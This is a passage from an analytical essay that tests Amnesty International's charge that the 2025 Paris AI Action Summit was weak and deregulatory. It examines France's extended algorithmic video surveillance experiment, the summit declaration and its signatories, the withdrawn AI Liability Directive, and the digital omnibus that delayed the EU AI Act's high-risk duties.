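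The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps revived France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance until the end of 2027, after a gap of almost a year. A deputy who had held hearings on the bill told colleagues that the organisers of the 2024 Games had run short of time with the technology, according to a committee record published by the Assemblée nationale. This is the best reason for an extension, because if operators received the software too late to learn how to use it, poor results in 2024 might be a poor guide to what it could do in 2030. The end date is odd, since it falls more than two years before the Games that were supposed to justify the experiment.

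Meanwhile, deputies were considering a separate bill on cameras in shops. Under the text the Assemblée nationale adopted, software would look for predefined events suggesting a risk of theft. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), the left-wing deputy Élisa Martin objected that the bill's sponsor, Paul Midy, spoke of "automatic image analysis" when the bill was really about algorithmic video surveillance. Midy later tried to add the measure to a broader security law, but a joint committee of the two houses removed it. According to La Quadrature du Net, many shops use such software anyway, although the Conseil d'État and the data protection authority have found it illegal.

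That wider law is known as RIPOST, from a French title that refers to "immediate responses" to public disorder. Parliament adopted it in July 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August in decision 2026-915 DC, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported. The Council struck out some clauses, including one on pseudonyms for police officers that it found too vague in scope, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The camera provisions survived and are now article 50 of the published law.

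The experiment now runs until 31 December 2030, five years and nine months after the original end date. The text that deputies voted on, in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026), also extends the software's use beyond events and transport. It allows the software in and around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these sites.

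The length of a permit depends on the place:

| Where the software runs | How long a permit lasts |
|---|---|
| Events and the transport serving them | Up to one month, renewable |
| Listed sites facing exceptional circumstances | Up to three months, renewable |
| Listed sites facing a permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone cameras |

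La Quadrature du Net argues that the renewable three-month permits could make surveillance almost permanent. The rule for sites facing a permanent risk supports that conclusion more strongly. Prefects normally authorise cameras for five years at a time, so a single permit at such a site could last for the rest of the experiment. The text requires prefects to suspend a permit as soon as its conditions are no longer met, much as the Council had insisted in 2023, but a risk that officials have classed as permanent is unlikely to end.

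The new wording also strengthens Amnesty's objection about protest. The 2023 law referred only to sporting, recreational and cultural events, but the 2026 text adds "events" of no specified kind. That could include political rallies if they are large enough or otherwise particularly exposed to the risks in the law. A square outside a public building could qualify as the surroundings of a listed site. The text also replaces the 2023 list of services that could act on an alert with the vaguer "competent security services".

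Amnesty's prediction of permanence has therefore held up well, though it has not literally come true. The law still has an end date and bans facial recognition in article 10, the experiment did lapse for almost a year, and lawmakers refused to include shops. But Parliament widened the experiment after an evaluation that gave it little reason to, which is the strongest point in Amnesty's favour. Patchy results can justify a longer trial, but they are a poor argument for using the software in more places, unless the new sites are mainly the enclosed spaces where it worked best. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net noted that it was still not known what was on the minister's list or whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

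## Whether the summit's declaration was weak and deregulatory

Amnesty accused the summit of deregulation but never discussed the Paris declaration. Whether the accusation also fits the declaration depends on what "deregulation" means. In the strict sense, it means repealing, weakening or delaying legal duties that governments have already adopted, or withdrawing duties they have formally proposed. Signing a non-binding text and deciding not to adopt new rules are different acts, and a government can do any one of the three without the others. The EU, for instance, often signs non-binding declarations while keeping strict law at home.

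### What the declaration contains

The AI Action Summit declaration has six numbered paragraphs. It lists priorities such as wider access to AI, sustainability, good effects on jobs and closer international cooperation, then describes a few projects to deliver them.

The declaration mentions human rights in two places. The signatories first write that the summit's approach will enable AI to be "human rights based", along with "human-centric", "ethical", "safe" and several other things. Later they underline the need for "a global reflection" that covers human rights law as well as innovation, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, but they promise nothing more than this reflection on human rights.

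The signatories are hardly more specific about safety. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and say they will keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They do not mention loss of control over AI systems or the use of AI to make weapons. They want to avoid "market concentration", but place this under the heading of making innovation thrive and don't explain how they would prevent it.

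The declaration's firmest promises on governance concern the United Nations. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, which UN members had agreed on in 2024. The General Assembly met this commitment in August 2025 by setting up both, though they can only discuss and advise.

The declaration contains no binding rules or prohibitions and omits almost everything Amnesty demanded. The words "regulation", "surveillance", "privacy", "discrimination" and "remedy" do not appear in it.

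A footnote in the Élysée's French text limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. This limit excludes autonomous weapons, one of the four dangers in the French section's dossier. It also seems inconsistent with the signatories' reference to humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. But it does not explain why the declaration omits Amnesty's other concerns, since police cameras and welfare algorithms are civil uses.

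The declaration is therefore weak, because it binds nobody and commits its signatories to little. It is less clearly a decision not to regulate, because the signatories leave each country to its own legal framework and neither endorse nor reject new law. That decision was more visible in the politics around the text. Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025) noted that governments broadly agreed that 2025 was not the year for new AI regulation.

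Nothing in the declaration is deregulatory in the strict sense. The EU and all 27 member states signed it nine days after the AI Act's first bans began to apply, and signing did not affect those bans.

### Who signed

The official text lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. They include China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

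Press counts of the declaration's signatories differ. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported more than 60 nations, while eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reported 61 countries. One likely reason is that a longer list was also circulating. The version on the Digital Watch site, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. It adds international bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face, and a few civil society groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it is unreliable for counting countries.

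The longer list suggests that some organisations campaigning for stricter technology rules thought the text worth supporting. A group can reasonably endorse a vague declaration, hoping to quote it back to governments later.

### The evidence for a deregulatory turn

In its March op-ed in The Wire, Amnesty relied mainly on what politicians said in Paris and what the European Commission did around the same time.

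Amnesty's most pointed claim was that President Macron had ignored human rights harms and binding regulation in his "opening speech". Amnesty probably meant his speech on the evening of 10 February, although it closed the first day. The official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), does read like a sales pitch. Macron talked about the private investment pledges, 35 sites ready for data centres and France's supply of nuclear electricity. He promised to simplify procedures and to run data-centre projects as France had run the restoration of Notre-Dame, with a clear deadline and somebody in charge.

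Macron did not mention human rights in the speech. He did say that France would keep defending copyright and protecting children, and that leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day. Apart from those remarks, Amnesty described the speech accurately.

The claim would be too strong if Amnesty meant it to cover the whole summit. On 11 February, shortly after JD Vance spoke, Macron told the plenary session, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Oman Observer reported that he also wanted to keep advancing international governance. According to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025), he stressed the need to ensure privacy, which is a human right. These press reports do not quote him on discrimination, police surveillance or redress. Amnesty had better grounds for saying that he ignored people already harmed by AI than for suggesting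 that he had no interest in rules.

Vance is the clearest example of what Amnesty feared. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry and, as Adamson and Madhani reported, complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The headline of *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025) quotes his own description of what he wanted. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style regulation. Trump had already acted on this view in January by revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI. That was deregulation in the strict sense, but it was American policy, and the host answered Vance from the same stage.

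Ursula von der Leyen's speech was more mixed than Amnesty's account suggests. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She then said, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters much the same and complained of "too much overlapping regulation", according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*.

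Cutting red tape can mean merging two forms that ask for the same information, or it can mean dropping a protection. Neither commissioner said in Paris which they meant. Von der Leyen did not mention human rights and described the AI Act only as a safety law, although its purposes include protecting fundamental rights. That omission gives some support to Amnesty's suspicion that rights had become a lower priority for the Commission.

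### The AI Liability Directive

Amnesty's best evidence was the European Commission's handling of the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to make it easier for people to sue over damage involving AI. Claimants normally have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is difficult when they cannot see how a system works.

The directive would have helped claimants by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. It would also have helped them prove causation. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, and that the output had led to the damage, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output unless the company proved otherwise.

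The Commission listed the proposed directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen spoke in Paris, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Nobody lost an existing right, because the directive had never become law. Still, withdrawing a formal proposal is deregulation as defined above, and the directive would have strengthened the access to remedy that Amnesty was asking for.

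The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. Under it, software counts as a product, and manufacturers are liable for defects even if nobody proves fault. The directive provides compensation for physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination as such, so it would not help a lone mother whom a benefits algorithm had unfairly singled out.

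In the op-ed, Amnesty also complained that the Commission was "downgrading corporate accountability rules". This very probably refers to the Commission's proposal of late February 2025 to delay and narrow large companies' duty to check their supply chains for human rights abuses. The law imposing that duty was already in force, and due diligence across the supply chain was another of Amnesty's demands.

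### What the other critics wanted

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. He denied that Britain was following the United States.

The United States refused to sign for other reasons, though it is less clear which. eWeek pointed to the Trump administration's reluctance to cooperate with China and its hostility to diversity and inclusion policies, which made a pledge of "inclusive" AI unwelcome.

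Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, thought the summit had neglected safety. Amodei wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, its economic effects and the need for democracies to stay ahead. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, made the criticism closest to Amnesty's. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* accused the summit of "paying lip service to human rights" and of shifting towards deregulation.

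Most of these complaints are better explained by the declaration's emptiness than by a fair balance between opposed camps. Britain said it lacked clarity, safety campaigners said it lacked measures against serious risks, and ARTICLE 19 said its words on human rights had little substance. These critics disagreed about what should have been promised, but each thought the governments had promised too little.

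The United States refused to sign even this modest text, although its vice president was the most open advocate of deregulation at the summit. If the declaration had been deregulatory, one would expect the United States to have been among the first to sign. Its refusal counts against calling the declaration deregulatory, though not conclusively, because the US objections to "inclusive" AI and to China would apply to almost any shared text.

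Defenders of the summit tended to point to its projects rather than the declaration's wording. The main project was Current AI, a new foundation for open datasets and tools, which had backing from governments, philanthropies and companies. The declaration names nine founding members of the related platform for public interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform's planned work includes audits, transparency, technical assistance and computing power. Adamson and Madhani reported that analysts saw Current AI as a chance to counterbalance private companies' dominance.

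This defence has some merit. If a welfare agency in Nairobi can use an open model that outsiders can inspect, claimants may more easily find out why a system flagged them. Money for audits could also help the underfunded groups that Amnesty wanted included in the discussions. But treating AI as a public good mainly addresses who owns it and who can access it. A public body can still discriminate when it runs an open, publicly funded system. The declaration also gives nobody the right to sue over a breach.

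### The digital omnibus

Events in Brussels after the summit are a better test of Amnesty's warning. In November 2025, eight months after the op-ed, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. It covered the AI Act, the rules on cookies and the GDPR, which the claimants against France's benefits agency partly rely on.

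Legislators amended the AI Act quickly. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) sets out the new timetable for the high-risk duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
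|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as policing, migration and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Delaying duties already adopted is deregulation in the strict sense, so Amnesty's warning proved correct on this point. The delay also affects the part of the Act that matters most to Amnesty. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that the extra 16 months apply to "deployers", the organisations that use a system, as well as to developers. Police forces, border agencies and welfare offices are all deployers. People these bodies assess in 2027 will lack safeguards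 that the original law would have given them.

The retreat was nevertheless limited. Legislators kept the core duties for the listed high-risk uses, including risk management, good data and human oversight. They also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. They added a prohibition as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the new restrictions also cover AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

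Some critics of the omnibus thought that it deregulated too little. The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the AI Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that Brussels had only bought itself time. That seems about right for the final content of the law. But the postponement makes more than a cosmetic difference to anyone affected by a high-risk system before December 2027, and it makes a second postponement easier to imagine.

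Meanwhile, EU regulation of the most powerful AI has become stricter. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It can evaluate these models and restrict their sale. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August.

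This makes "deregulation" a misleading description of EU policy as a whole. But the powers that took effect on time mostly address the concerns of people like Tegmark and Amodei, while the postponed duties are closer to Amnesty's concerns. A rights campaigner could fairly see the timetable as a choice of priorities, even if late standards explain much of the delay.

Von der Leyen had promised to reduce burdens on business before the February 2025 Paris summit, and governments had been worrying about Europe's competitiveness for even longer. The summit gave leaders a prominent place to announce a policy they already had, so it would be a mistake to blame it for the omnibus.

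### Could a summit have produced binding law?

Macron still defended European rules a year later, at the next summit in New Delhi. He said Europe was determined to "continue to shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India, but was "not blindly focused on regulation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he’s determined to ‘shape rules’ with allies* (2026).

In its March 2025 op-ed, Amnesty said human rights regulation was unlikely to be high on India's agenda, given the country's record with facial recognition and automated welfare. When the New Delhi summit closed in February 2026, Erika Guevara-Rosas judged the whole series of summits ineffective. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, she said the meetings had promoted "soft governance instruments" while governments and industry deepened their alliances. She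 again called for binding rules, clear prohibitions and ways for the public to take part.

Amnesty expected too much if it expected the summits to make law. Leaders who meet for two days cannot draft a treaty, and national parliaments would usually have to approve one afterwards. A text that China, the United Arab Emirates, the Vatican and the EU can all accept will also tend to be general. If the hosts had insisted on enforceable duties, they would very probably have got far fewer than 60 signatures.

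Summits can still help produce binding law if officials do the work beforehand. Governments negotiated the UN climate convention for more than a year before leaders began signing it at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a comparable binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Its weaknesses, which Amnesty would recognise, include an exemption for national security and considerable freedom for states in how they apply it to private companies.

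In the Paris declaration, governments acknowledged the "works" of the Council of Europe in a long list of initiatives, but did not mention the convention or encourage anyone to join it. They could easily have done both, or set a date for talks on a short list of prohibited uses. Before the summit, Satija had asked them to move towards binding regulation, which is much less than adopting it in Paris, but the declaration does not do even that. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, signed the convention in March 2025 and would be well placed to ask other governments to sign it too.
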